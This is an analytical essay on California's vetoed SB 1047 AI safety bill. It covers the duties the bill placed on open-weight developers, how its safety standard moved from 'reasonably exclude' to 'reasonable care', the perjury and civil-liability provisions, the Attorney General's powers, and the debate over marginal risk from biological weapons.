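Suppose that a model can find unknown flaws in the software of water-treatment plants and write working attacks on them, a task that otherwise only a few specialists could do. A user could use that skill through a tutoring app, a programming assistant or a simple program written at home. If the weights are public, an attacker can use the model without anyone else's product and is unlikely to obey rules about deployment. Howard acknowledged that another developer could always remove the safeguards from an open-source system, and that regulation can only define what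 is legal. The comparison with motors fails in this case because the model gives the attacker a skill that is hard to get elsewhere, whereas a bomb-maker can buy a motor anywhere.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably question whether real models provide anything so rare. They wrote that information on making pathogens was already online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, working in a laboratory and spreading the pathogen. Their claim was about what models could do in early 2024, and a more capable model could make it false. Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some precautions make sense for the model and others for the system or its use, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful.

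SB 1047 mostly addressed harms so severe that few people can cause them, and a rare skill matters most for such harms. The argument about applications is therefore weaker against this bill than it would be against a law on phishing or biased hiring software. But a dangerous skill can also have good uses, since a defender could use the same model to find and repair the flaws at the water plant. The bill didn't specify how a developer should weigh that benefit against the risk of an attack.

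### How uncertainty could deter a safe release

Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, a newsletter article from late July 2024, based its case mainly on this uncertainty. The bill's duties extended to derivatives, and the article argued that Meta probably couldn't stop others from removing a model's safeguards. If one interpretation of the law exposed Meta to millions of dollars in liability, a cautious lawyer would advise against publishing the weights, even if Meta might win in court.

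The article compared AI developers with truck manufacturers, who couldn't certify that nobody would ever turn a truck into a bomb using fertiliser and diesel fuel. According to the article, it was hard to predict whether Meta could defend a release by pointing to the model's benefits for cybersecurity.

*Understanding AI* acknowledged that the bill would affect only models larger than any Meta had yet released, but suggested that the result might be a market with powerful closed models and much weaker open ones.

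The August change to "reasonable care" partly answered the question about trucks because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, that standard weighs costs against benefits. However, the final text listed four considerations for judging a developer's care, and none mentioned benefits. One was how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of other developers of "comparably powerful models". Developers that keep their weights private can monitor users and withdraw access, so if most of the comparable developers did this, a company that published its weights might have looked careless. The considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so a lawyer could not have been sure how much this comparison would matter.

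Ng raised a related worry in a second letter, *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, written before the August amendments. A developer might take sensible precautions today and face a jury several years later, when views about AI have changed. This worry is greater for open-weight models because the developer can't withdraw them later.

In his letter, Ng also quoted a duty to protect a model and its derivatives against "unsafe post-training modifications" and asked how anyone could comply. In the final text, this was a cybersecurity duty that applied before training, and it covered only derivatives "controlled by the developer". Ng's quotation has an ellipsis where those words would go. The duty was mainly about intruders, and it gave open developers less reason to worry than the rules about release did.

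### Lessig, Mowshowitz and existing negligence law

Lawrence Lessig (2024), in *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, answered members of Congress who had written that the bill would make the original developer liable when someone else misused its technology. He was right that misuse alone would not have made the developer liable. The developer would also have had to violate one of its duties. He added that open-source licences, which usually disclaim responsibility for harm, don't override the ordinary duty to take care. The bill would have reinforced this by voiding contract terms that shifted liability for violations of the bill onto users in exchange for access.

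Lessig also argued that the bill would make open models more attractive. He compared the shutdown capability to a circuit breaker in an electrical grid. In his view, a company that builds a product on an unreasonably dangerous model could itself be sued, so it should prefer a model that someone can shut down in an emergency.

This argument works for models that run on the developer's servers, but not for downloaded weights. As Lessig noted, the shutdown duty didn't extend to copies that other people controlled, so a startup running its own copy would have had no shutdown mechanism from Meta. The published safety protocol might have helped the startup more, since it would have described how Meta tested modified versions.

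Lessig overstated his case when he wrote that the bill did nothing to "restrict access" to models. SB 1047 prohibited a developer from making a covered model available if it posed an unreasonable risk, which is a conditional restriction on access. Lessig was responding to an argument about federal policy. According to House Science Committee Democrats (2024), the National Telecommunications and Information Administration had advised in July against restricting open weights for the time being and recommended monitoring the risks.

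Mowshowitz admitted that the bill would keep a model's weights private in one situation, where the developer would otherwise have published them but couldn't do so while taking reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe. He thought that such a release should not happen. He argued that if the bill burdened open models more than closed ones, it would be because open models were more dangerous.

That is a reasonable defence of banning dangerous releases, but it assumes that companies and courts can tell which releases are dangerous. *Understanding AI* raised the concern that a company might never publish a model because its lawyers couldn't be confident of winning in court, even if a court would have found the release reasonable.

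Mowshowitz also replied that developers already faced this problem. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the state's general rule on "ordinary care" as existing law, and SB 1047 left other legal duties in place. If Meta carelessly released a model that enabled a disaster, the victims could sue with or without the bill.

A rough calculation shows how much the bill might have added to Meta's expected legal costs. Suppose a model cost $278 million in compute, and Meta's lawyers see a 1% chance that the company will have to pay $500 million in damages under existing law. The expected cost is $5 million. SB 1047 allowed a penalty of up to 10% of the compute cost, or $27.8 million, for a first violation that caused harm. At the same 1% chance, the penalty adds at most $278,000.

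But the bill could also have made it easier to win a case against Meta, because the Attorney General could sue and would have the company's safety protocol and audit reports as evidence. If Meta's chance of losing rose to 2%, the expected cost would be about $10.6 million, more than double the original figure. The protocol could equally have lowered that chance by helping Meta prove it had been careful. The probabilities are invented, but they suggest that the deterrent effect depended less on the new fine than on how the bill changed the odds in court.

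The Attorney General could also have asked a court for an injunction. For open weights, an injunction would be much more useful before publication than after, so a developer might have worried about a delayed release as well as a later lawsuit.

### Open releases after the veto

DeepSeek published the weights of V3 soon after the veto, but the model's reported training compute was far below the bill's threshold, so the release doesn't show what a company would have done under the bill's duties. But the strong results of R1, which DeepSeek built on V3, weaken the prediction that open models below the threshold would be far behind closed ones.

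California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a transparency report for each model they release, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They must explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but the law doesn't set a standard for these disclosures. A company publishing the weights of a very large model would have to describe its assessment but wouldn't face SB 1047's prohibition on releases that pose an unreasonable risk. Even if companies keep publishing weights under SB 53, that won't show whether they would have done so under SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed.

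## Whether developers had to prove their models safe

SB 1047 set how confident a company had to be that a covered model was safe before releasing it, openly or otherwise. The California Legislature never required proof, though opponents often said that companies would have to guarantee or prove safety, which nobody can do. The Legislature changed the standard three times, and the earliest version was the hardest to meet.

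Suppose a company has trained a covered model and wants to know whether it could help someone attack an electricity grid. Its testers make 3,000 attempts, some with copies fine-tuned to misbehave, and every attempt fails. Treat these as a random sample of what real attackers would try, each with the same chance *p* of success. The chance of seeing no success at all is then

(1 − *p*)^3000,

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The result is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 1 in 1,000, or ten successes in 10,000 real attempts. It also provides no evidence about methods that the testers didn't think of.

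### From excluding a possibility to taking care

| Text | What the developer had to do |
|---|---|
| February to May | "Reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one |
| 5 June | Give "reasonable assurance" that the model did not have a hazardous capability and would not come close to one |
| 20 June and 3 July | Give reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or enable critical harm |
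| August | Take "reasonable care" to prevent such a risk |

A hazardous capability was one that made a catastrophe, such as a mass-casualty weapon, significantly easier to cause. Under the bill's April text, the company with 3,000 failed attempts would probably not have met the standard. The word "reasonably" would have let it dismiss far-fetched dangers, but a known method of attack that it hadn't tried would have been hard to rule out. The text also required a margin for safety and counted capabilities that appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model. Missing the standard would not by itself have stopped the release, but the company would have lost an exemption and had to follow the bill's ordinary duties.

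In April, reasonable assurance was already the bill's standard for the safety protocol as a whole. On 5 June the California Legislature extended it to the tests and the exemption, and added that it "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". The company would then have needed good grounds to believe its model lacked the skill. It could have pointed to the failed attempts, its testers' expertise and any mistakes the model made in the easier steps of an attack. The untried method would have weakened this argument but not necessarily defeated it.

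After the 20 June rewrite of the bill, a developer had to show only that the remaining risk was not unreasonable, instead of showing that its model lacked a dangerous skill. A developer could have conceded that its model might know something about attacking power grids and relied partly on safeguards to meet this standard.

Reasonable care, the August standard, concerns the developer's conduct. The main question would have been whether a careful developer would have tried the method the company had not tried. If so, the company would have fallen short even if its model turned out to be harmless. If no careful developer would have thought of the method, the company would have had a good defence even if an attacker later succeeded.

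### The exemption and the catch-22

A developer could claim the limited duty exemption before or after training. Before training, it could do so only if the planned model would be no more capable than an existing model that already had the exemption, or than one outside the bill's definition that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities. After training, the developer had to test the finished model and could claim the exemption based on the results. A developer that misjudged its model in good faith before training could avoid a penalty by reporting the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopping operation of the model until it met the ordinary duties.

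CalChamber argued, in a passage that the privacy committee reproduced in June, that a developer had to train a model to test it but could not train it until it decided whether the model qualified. CalChamber called this "a perpetual catch-22" that prevented developers from "training frontier models altogether".

CalChamber misread the bill. Claiming the exemption had been optional since April, and a developer that didn't claim it could train a model once it had taken the required precautions. Even the original bill, which made the judgement compulsory, only required a developer to determine whether it could declare the model safe. A developer that couldn't do so could still train the model under the ordinary duties. The early exemption didn't depend on testing the new model either, because a developer can roughly predict a model's general ability from the compute and data it plans to use.

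But CalChamber was right that the early exemption would have been useless for frontier models, because a model meant to be more capable than all others has no equally capable, harmless model to be compared with.

CalChamber could also have made a better argument, that the bill required some developers to judge a model before it existed. Under the 5 June text, a developer without the exemption had to "refrain from initiating training" if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use the model's hazardous capabilities to cause critical harm. At that stage, the company in the example would have had no failed attempts to cite, only forecasts from smaller models and its plans for keeping the new one secure. A critic quoted in Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047* came closer to this argument, calling the bill "likely naive" about what anyone can do before training.

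The privacy committee accepted CalChamber's criticism that developers couldn't obtain the exemption from the bill's duties. It wrote that the passage explained why developers were in "an impossible position". The committee did not mention that the exemption was optional or that developers had a second chance after training. It then deleted the exemption, which it also disliked for its own reasons, and left the duties in place.

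Even after the rewrite, a developer had to write a protocol before training began. The protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk. This required a judgement about the developer's plan, which could include testing the model during training and stopping if the results were alarming.

### Claims that developers had to guarantee safety

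The coalition letter published by R Street Institute, and in June by the International Center for Law & Economics as *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024), claimed that the exemption "would require developers to guarantee" that nobody could misuse their models. This was wrong because developers didn't have to seek the exemption, and neither the standard used for it in the spring nor the one used on 5 June amounted to a guarantee.

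The Chamber of Progress made a similar mistake by shortening a quotation. In *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, it wrote that anyone developing a covered model must affirm that the model "does not have a hazardous capability and will not come close to possessing" one. In the 5 June text, those words follow the phrase "provide reasonable assurance that", which makes the affirmation a statement of confidence rather than a statement of fact.

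Its earlier letter, *CA SB 1047 AI Safety Bill OPPOSE* (2024), made a stronger case. The trade association exaggerated when it wrote that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm", since the bill concerned only catastrophic ones. But it correctly quoted the rule about fine-tuning by outside experts, and its conclusion that declaring a covered model safe before training seemed "effectively impossible" was defensible for a frontier model under the original bill.

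The bill's annual certification is good evidence against the claim that developers had to guarantee safety. Under the 5 June text, a developer had to describe the "nature and magnitude" of any hazardous capabilities its model had or might reasonably have, and assess the risk that its protocol would fail to prevent harm. Those requirements would make little sense if the developer had to prove its model posed no danger. The July text kept similar requirements. Andreessen Horowitz quoted them in its August letter and objected to the perjury penalty attached to them.

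The bill's opponents used the word "guarantee", and so did the privacy committee, which supported it. On 18 June the committee wrote that the original developer was responsible for "guaranteeing the safety" of a model that others had lightly fine-tuned, although the clause ruling out certainty had been in the bill for nearly two weeks. The committee was discussing fine-tuning and may have chosen the word carelessly, but it was as inaccurate there as in the coalition's letter.

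### The Caltech researchers and Fei-Fei Li

Brookings used the clause on certainty to respond to a letter from researchers at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) who opposed the bill. It agreed with them that guaranteeing the safety of every possible use was "virtually impossible", but pointed out that when their letter appeared, the bill required only reasonable assurance.

Brookings was right that the bill didn't demand certainty. If the Caltech researchers claimed it did, they misread it. But Brookings quoted only two words of their letter, "virtually impossible", which don't establish what the researchers thought the bill required. The phrase is correct as a statement about AI models, and 3,000 failed attempts, or even 3 million, wouldn't change that.

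The phrase "every possible use" comes from Li (2024), *California's well-intended AI bill will harm the U.S. ecosystem*. Li wrote that if someone misused a model, the bill would hold its original developer liable as well as the person responsible, and then that no developer can "predict every possible use of their model". She was therefore describing what a developer would need to do to avoid liability, and did not mention certifying or proving anything.

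Li's argument still overstated the bill, which would have made developers liable only for breaching duties that concerned critical harm. The example company would not have been liable under SB 1047 for failing to predict that someone would use its model to cheat in an exam or defame a neighbour. It would have needed to consider how people might misuse the model to attack the power grid. In an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Li that her essay didn't match his understanding of what the bill required.

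The 5 June text had contained a fairly specific answer to Li's worry. A developer could not reasonably claim the exemption if it ignored "reasonably foreseeable" risks. A risk counted as foreseeable if another developer of a comparable model, or a recognised standards or testing body, had identified it by the time of release. The definition left open whether other risks could count, but it gave developers a starting point. It applied only to the exemption, and both were removed on 20 June, almost seven weeks before Li's essay.

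### What reasonable assurance did mean

Andreessen Horowitz complained on 2 August that the bill explained only what reasonable assurance was not, and gave "no guidance" on how much confidence short of certainty was enough. The complaint had merit, because the bill's definition didn't indicate whether a company had done enough if it was 70% confident that its model was safe, or even 99% confident.

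Developers would have had a little more guidance on what "reasonable assurance" meant. Auditors use the phrase for a high but not absolute level of confidence, though the bill didn't refer to their usage. The 5 June text also directed the Frontier Model Division to propose jury instructions that would take into account how rigorous a developer's protocol was and how it compared with those of similar developers. But the courts' rule-making body could have rejected the instructions, and they would have come too late for the first companies to train covered models.

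The firm's complaint is also hard to reconcile with the claim that developers had to guarantee safety. If the bill required some unknown level of confidence short of certainty, it did not require a guarantee.

### What the August change gained and lost

The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* announced the change to a reasonable care standard. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a reply to Democrats in Congress, supporters explained that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers can't foresee every harm. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) described the new standard as well established and said it included following safety standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. That overstated the requirement, because according to Mowshowitz developers only had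 to consider guidance.

Brookings judged that the change to reasonable care probably brought less rigour in safety but more legal certainty, because courts have applied that standard for hundreds of years. The gain in certainty was limited. No court had applied the standard to a frontier AI model, so a company's lawyers would have known which questions a court would ask but not how it would answer them.

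The loss of rigour would have been clearest where the whole industry tested poorly. For example, every company might skip testing whether many copies of a model, working together for weeks, could break into a power grid, because such tests are expensive. None of them could then honestly have given reasonable assurance about that kind of attack, as the earlier text required. Under the final text, each could have argued that its precautions were as good as its competitors', although a court could still have found the entire industry careless.

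The final text also kept the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. According to Mowshowitz's guide, the tests had to establish that the risk was not unreasonable, so good conduct alone would not have been enough. The company would still have had to reach a conclusion about its model's risk and be able to defend it.

Some critics changed their argument after the bill was amended. House Science Committee Democrats wrote on 19 August that the amendments had brought "additional flexibility and clarity", but objected that the standards and tests the bill relied on were still immature.

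Other opponents adopted the bill's new wording but repeated the old claim. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), which R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047* dates to 27 August, described the bill as requiring developers to provide "reasonable care" that their models "won't create harm". The amended bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, not to promise that no harm would occur. The letter also quoted members of Congress on the difficulty of certifying "certain outcomes". That quotation apparently came from a letter of 15 August, before the amended text appeared. The final bill's statement of compliance concerned a company's own duties, not outcomes.

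Journalists could give the same impression. Ghaffary's (2024) Bloomberg report on the Assembly's 28 August vote opened by describing a bill that required companies "to make sure their technology doesn't cause major harm".

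## Prison, perjury and civil liability

A developer that fell short of these standards risked a lawsuit from the Attorney General. In a June 2024 letter to legislators, Y Combinator argued that because of the bill's penalty of perjury, developers also "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California’s AI safety bill* quotes the passage, and ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation* reports that more than 140 companies signed the letter.

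The bill did contain a perjury penalty. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed the 20 June text in its analysis. In that text, the penalty applied to the annual certification, in which a senior officer described the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the safety protocol would fail. Another certification was due within 30 days of a model's first release. The 5 June text had also applied the penalty to claims for the limited duty exemption.

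### Four statements under penalty of perjury

In California, a person commits perjury by making a statement they know is false, on a matter of some importance, under oath or under penalty of perjury. The sentence is two to four years. The state's Penal Code treats flatly asserting something one doesn't know to be true as equivalent to asserting something one knows to be false. An honest belief is a defence, even if mistaken.

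In the earlier example, a company tested whether its model could help someone attack a power grid. Its chief technology officer has to sign the certification, and she writes that, judging by the tests, the model is unlikely to be much help. If an attacker uses the model to black out a city six months later, her forecast was wrong, but she has not committed perjury, because she believed it. Y Combinator's letter described this situation but misread the bill.

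If she swore that every attempted attack had failed but had never opened the test report, she would be in more danger, because she would be making an unqualified statement without knowing whether it was true. She could protect herself by writing that she was relying on a summary from her safety team.

Whether omitting a risk is perjury depends on what the signer knew. If nobody at the company had thought of a method of attack, leaving it out was not a lie. If the signer knew that the method worked and left it out of her sworn account of the harms the model might reasonably cause, a prosecutor could argue that the omission made the account false. That would be harder to prove than an outright lie, such as swearing that no test had succeeded when she had watched one succeed.

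Wiener called the jail claim "categorically false" and "a scare tactic". He wrote that perjury requires an intentional lie, whether on a tax return or a driving licence application, and that incorrect predictions about a model are not perjury. He was right about predictions, but "intentional lie" slightly understates how strictly the law treats someone who swears to things she hasn't checked.

Y Combinator also called the penalty a standard of product liability that applied to no other product, but perjury depends on what an officer swore, not on what the product did. Andreessen Horowitz's earlier page, *SB 1047 What You Need to Know with Anjney Midha*, was much closer to the bill's text. It warned that misrepresenting a model's capabilities to the new agency could lead to jail for perjury, which would have been accurate with the word "knowingly" added.

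*Block SB 1047*, published by From the New World, quotes the Senate Appropriations Committee as expecting the wider perjury law to cost counties "hundreds of thousands of dollars" in incarceration. Opponents could cite this estimate, which confirms that the penalty was real. But it doesn't support Y Combinator's claim, because the cost of jailing perjurers has no bearing on whether a wrong forecast is perjury.

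### Swearing to a judgement

In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz argued more carefully that officers would have to swear to imprecise things, such as the "magnitude" of harms that had never happened, and decide which risks to include. The firm thought this would frighten developers. It also expected lawyers to recommend listing every imaginable risk, which would make the certifications less informative.

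Suppose an engineer emails the chief technology officer to say that the model might, with a lot of extra work, help someone attack the power grid. The officer thinks the engineer is mistaken and leaves the danger out of her certification. After an attack, a prosecutor finds the email and argues that she knew about the danger. She has a good defence but would rather not need it, so her next certification runs to forty pages, with one line on the serious danger. Worse, the company's lawyers might discourage engineers from putting their doubts in writing.

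As evidence, the firm cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed more than a certain amount. That is a correlation from a different field, but the same could plausibly happen with safety reports.

The firm overstated its case in two ways. It said officers might face criminal liability for omitting a dire consequence "regardless of likelihood", but the certification covered harms that a model might "reasonably" cause. It also complained that developers had never had to certify a product's risks under penalty of perjury before selling it. Under the June text, the first certification was due after release. The complaint would have applied to the spring versions of the bill, which let a developer certify a model as exempt before training it.

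Andrew Ng, who also feared that developers could be jailed, suggested in *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that a developer could rely on expert advice to show it had not intended to lie. The bill would have helped with this defence by requiring the signing officer to describe the materials she had reviewed and name any outside parties she had relied on. An honest officer would therefore have produced much of the evidence for her own defence when she filled in the form.

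Brookings noted that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove. It also mentioned a warning that an ambitious prosecutor might use the provision against developers. The threat of prosecution can influence a cautious lawyer's advice even if prosecutors seldom carry it out.

In August, the California Legislature replaced the certification with an unsworn statement of compliance that had nearly the same contents and schedule. A separate clause barred false or materially misleading statements about a safety protocol if they violated other state law, so it mostly repeated existing prohibitions. According to Brookings, California's usual civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government replaced perjury. The bill's supporters correctly wrote in the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* that the amended bill contained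 no criminal penalties.

The amendment left some reason for caution. Andreessen Horowitz had also warned that competitors could obtain confidential reports through a public records request. The final text exempted safety protocols and audit reports from such requests but did not mention the statements of compliance, which would have contained the company's assessment of what might go wrong. Other exemptions in the public records law might have protected the statements, but a lawyer would still have had a reason to recommend vague wording.

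### What negligence law already covered

Wiener also objected to the claim that SB 1047 created new liability. He argued that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model's size.

He was relying on the rule of ordinary care that the California Senate Judiciary Committee had listed as existing law. To win under it, an injured person has to show that the developer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury.

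Andreessen Horowitz replied that this liability was narrower than Wiener suggested. Contracts govern most software use, and under the *economic loss rule* a customer who has lost only money usually has to sue for breach of contract, not negligence. The firm cited *Sheen v. Wells Fargo* (2022), in which the California Supreme Court refused to let a borrower sue his bank for negligence over its handling of his request to modify a loan.

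In the blackout example, the rule would affect some victims more than others. A patient whose ventilator fails has suffered a physical injury and has no contract with the developer, so the rule would not block a claim. A company that paid for the model and lost sales when it failed would probably have only its contract to rely on. A shopkeeper who had to close for a week has no contract and has lost only money, and so may get nothing. In 2019 the same court rejected claims by businesses that had lost trade because of a large gas leak near Los Angeles.

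Wiener's statement that "any harmed party" could sue was therefore too broad. But the firm's counterpoint doesn't apply to deaths and injuries, which were the bill's main concern. It is stronger for cyberattacks, where much of a $500 million loss might be lost business.

Y Combinator objected more fundamentally that responsibility for misuse should rest with "those who abuse these tools". In July, Anthropic (2024) answered a similar argument in a letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic argued that if a terrorist uses a laptop to plan an attack, nobody should blame the manufacturer, because it could not realistically have prevented the attack. But an AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that it has a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. This argument is persuasive for models that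 the developer runs itself, but weaker for open weights, because users can remove the refusals.

### What the Attorney General could do

SB 1047 would have added the Attorney General as a plaintiff who could sue a developer for violating the bill without having been injured. The Attorney General could have asked for damages, court orders and a penalty payable to the state.

According to the privacy committee's summary, the June text set the penalty at up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. By August the percentages applied only to the cost of the computing power used in training. For a model that had just crossed the bill's $100 million threshold, the maximum was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. For the $278 million model in the earlier example, the maximums would have been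 $27.8 million and $83.4 million.

A court could also have ordered a company to shut down or delete a model. Andreessen Horowitz called these "extraordinary remedies" that went well beyond existing tort law. That was a fair description of deletion, which would destroy a model that had cost at least $100 million to make. The final text no longer named either remedy, but it allowed injunctions and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate", so a judge might still have ordered them.

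Wiener described these powers differently on 1 July, saying the Attorney General could sue "if and only if" a developer neglected its safety evaluation or precautions "and if a catastrophe then occurs". He misread the text then in print, dated 20 June. According to the committee's summary, the Attorney General could seek "preventive relief" against an imminent risk to public safety, before any catastrophe. It listed shutdown, deletion and damages only for cases of harm or imminent risk, but stated no such limit for financial penalties. Brookings quoted Wiener's letter approvingly on perjury, but wrote that before August the Attorney General could have sued over negligent safety practices that had not yet harmed anyone.

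The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* made a similar mistake. It said a developer could owe damages only if several conditions were all met, starting with mass casualties or $500 million in damage. The bill's final text set no such minimum. If a company had guarded its weights carelessly and a thief had used them to steal $20 million, the Attorney General could have sued for damages and a penalty.

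### Anthropic's two letters

Anthropic, a developer of frontier models, did not support the bill in July. It objected mainly that the state could sue for large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred". The company had spent months writing its own safety policy, but found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. It argued that a state agency with no experience of building such models would probably do worse, and could impose its mistakes on the whole industry.

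Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each large developer would have to publish a safety protocol but could decide its contents. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer failed to write, publish or implement a protocol, lied about it, or had a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

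Deterrence works badly when a disaster would cost more than the company can pay. Suppose a $5 million test would remove a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 billion. The test prevents $10 million of expected harm, so it is worth running. But if the company has only $2 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $2 million, and it saves $3 million by skipping the test. A $27.8 million penalty that doesn't depend on harm would make running the test cheaper once the chance of being penalized for skipping it exceeds about 11%. These invented figures illustrate why Brookings thought the move away from enforcement before harm "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill.

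In August, legislators accepted much of Anthropic's proposal, and Wiener told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the amendments took the company's concerns into account.

| Anthropic's request | Final text |
|---|---|
| Narrow enforcement before harm | Penalties on developers generally require harm or an imminent threat; injunctions don't |
| Make the quality of the protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Accepted |
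| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Accepted, but an existing agency took over some of its powers |
| Remove "perjury" | Accepted |
| Secure a dangerous model's weights instead of deleting them | Neither remedy mentioned |
| Drop the rules on uniform prices for computing and models | Accepted |
| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident | Rejected; the limit stayed at 72 hours |

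Legislators limited penalties more than Anthropic had asked. The company wanted the state to be able to punish a developer for failing to write a protocol. Under the final text, such a developer would have faced a court order but no penalty, unless the failure had caused harm or created an imminent threat.

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom that the new version of the bill was about halfway between its proposal and the original. It believed that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was "not certain of this". It thought companies like itself could manage the burden of compliance, and it valued the duty to be honest with the public about safety protocols. It also worried that the Attorney General could still seek an injunction to enforce any part of the bill before any harm had occurred, which it called "a vector for overreach".

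That is an accurate reading of the final text. In September, Brookings wrote incorrectly that the Attorney General could now sue only once critical harm was imminent or had already occurred. That limit applied to penalties but not to injunctions, and even for penalties the harm did not have to be critical, since any bodily harm or property damage was enough. If the company in the example had skipped its $5 million test, and the bill required that test, the Attorney General could have asked a court to order it.

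In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic praised SB 1047 for leaving the details of safety protocols to the companies. When it endorsed SB 53 the following year, however, it contrasted that bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts", a criticism closer to its complaint of July 2024.

### Permission to release a model

Wiener also stated in his letter of 1 July that developers would not need "permission or a license from the government" to train or release a model. This was correct for training under every version of the bill, but whether it was correct for release depended on what counts as permission.

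The difficulty was that the 20 June text would have required developers, from 2028, to obtain an auditor's certificate before releasing a model. The Frontier Model Division would accredit the auditors for three years at a time, under standards that it set. California treats exhaust emissions in much the same way. A private garage inspects the car, but the state licenses the garage, and an owner whose car fails can't renew its registration. Wiener's sentence was literally defensible, as was the privacy committee's denial that the bill created a licensing regime. But a reader of his letter would not have guessed that a developer could not legally release a model if it couldn't find an accredited auditor willing to certify it.

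The requirement didn't last. On 2 August Andreessen Horowitz, which had good reason to mention a licence, quoted the bill only as requiring developers to "retain a third-party auditor". The final text required an annual audit from 2026 but no certificate before release. As Anthropic pointed out, developers would not have had to adopt the auditor's recommendations. They would have had to publish the report, with redactions, and send it to the Attorney General, who could have used a bad report as grounds for seeking an injunction. So Wiener's statement was accurate by the time Newsom received the bill.

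California has since returned to the idea of outside auditors. In September 2026, CIO Dive reported that Newsom had signed SB 813, which sets out how independent organisations can assess AI models for compliance with state law, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

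## The comparison with a search engine and the evidence on biological weapons

SB 1047's list of critical harms began with mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One way to dismiss this danger is to argue that a language model only repeats what a search engine would find, so it doesn't make an attack any easier and its developer should have no duty to prevent one.

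The argument combines the principle that a developer should answer only for what its model adds with the factual claim that models add little or nothing. The bill always included some version of the principle. In 2024 there was little evidence for or against the factual claim, and the best study so far came out after the veto.

### Who made the comparison

The clearest version of this comparison came from outside the debate over the bill. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defined *marginal risk* as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or existing technology, such as web search. For example, an open model adds no marginal risk by explaining biology that is already on Wikipedia.

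Their method has six steps. An analyst describes the attacker and the method of attack, then works out how serious the danger is without open models and how well society already defends against it. Next the analyst looks for evidence of how much open models add to the danger, considers how hard it would be to defend against the added danger, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of different harms against these steps and found six incomplete, though they noted that an incomplete analysis isn't necessarily wrong. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. For biological weapons, they concluded that there wasn't enough research to tell.

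Representative Zoe Lofgren cited their paper in a letter to Wiener dated 7 August, which House Science Committee Democrats published. She wrote that there was "little scientific evidence" of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating weapons, and complained that the bill neglected "demonstrable" risks such as misinformation. She described the research fairly, but the gap in evidence that the paper found doesn't show that the risk is small. The paper also discussed the open models of early 2024, whereas the bill covered larger models that nobody had released yet.

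Andreessen Horowitz compared the bill with existing laws, rather than a model with a search engine. It wrote that a bill aimed at AI would bring "little marginal benefit" because federal law already prohibits biological weapons. That prohibition applies to the attacker, while SB 1047 would have applied to a company whose model might help the attacker. Criminal law is unlikely to deter someone prepared to kill thousands of people, but a developer that tests its model might find the danger before an attacker does.

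Neither letter mentioned search engines. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had come closer in their essay on whether safety is a property of models, where they wrote that information on making pathogens was already online. The most direct reference to Google came from the bill's supporters, whose *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* said that the final text left out "bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable" and covered only marginal risks.

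### From "significantly more difficult" to "an ordinary person"

Until 20 June 2024, the comparison was part of the bill's definition of a hazardous capability. Under the 5 June wording, a model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to bring about a catastrophe that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without such a model. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted that wording in its analysis.

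The comparison excluded other covered models, unless they qualified for the limited duty exemption. A developer therefore couldn't excuse a dangerous model by pointing out that a competitor sold an equally dangerous one.

The committee thought the clause excused too much. It wrote that the bill might not cover an autonomous robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the robot's creator "could just as easily have picked up a knife".

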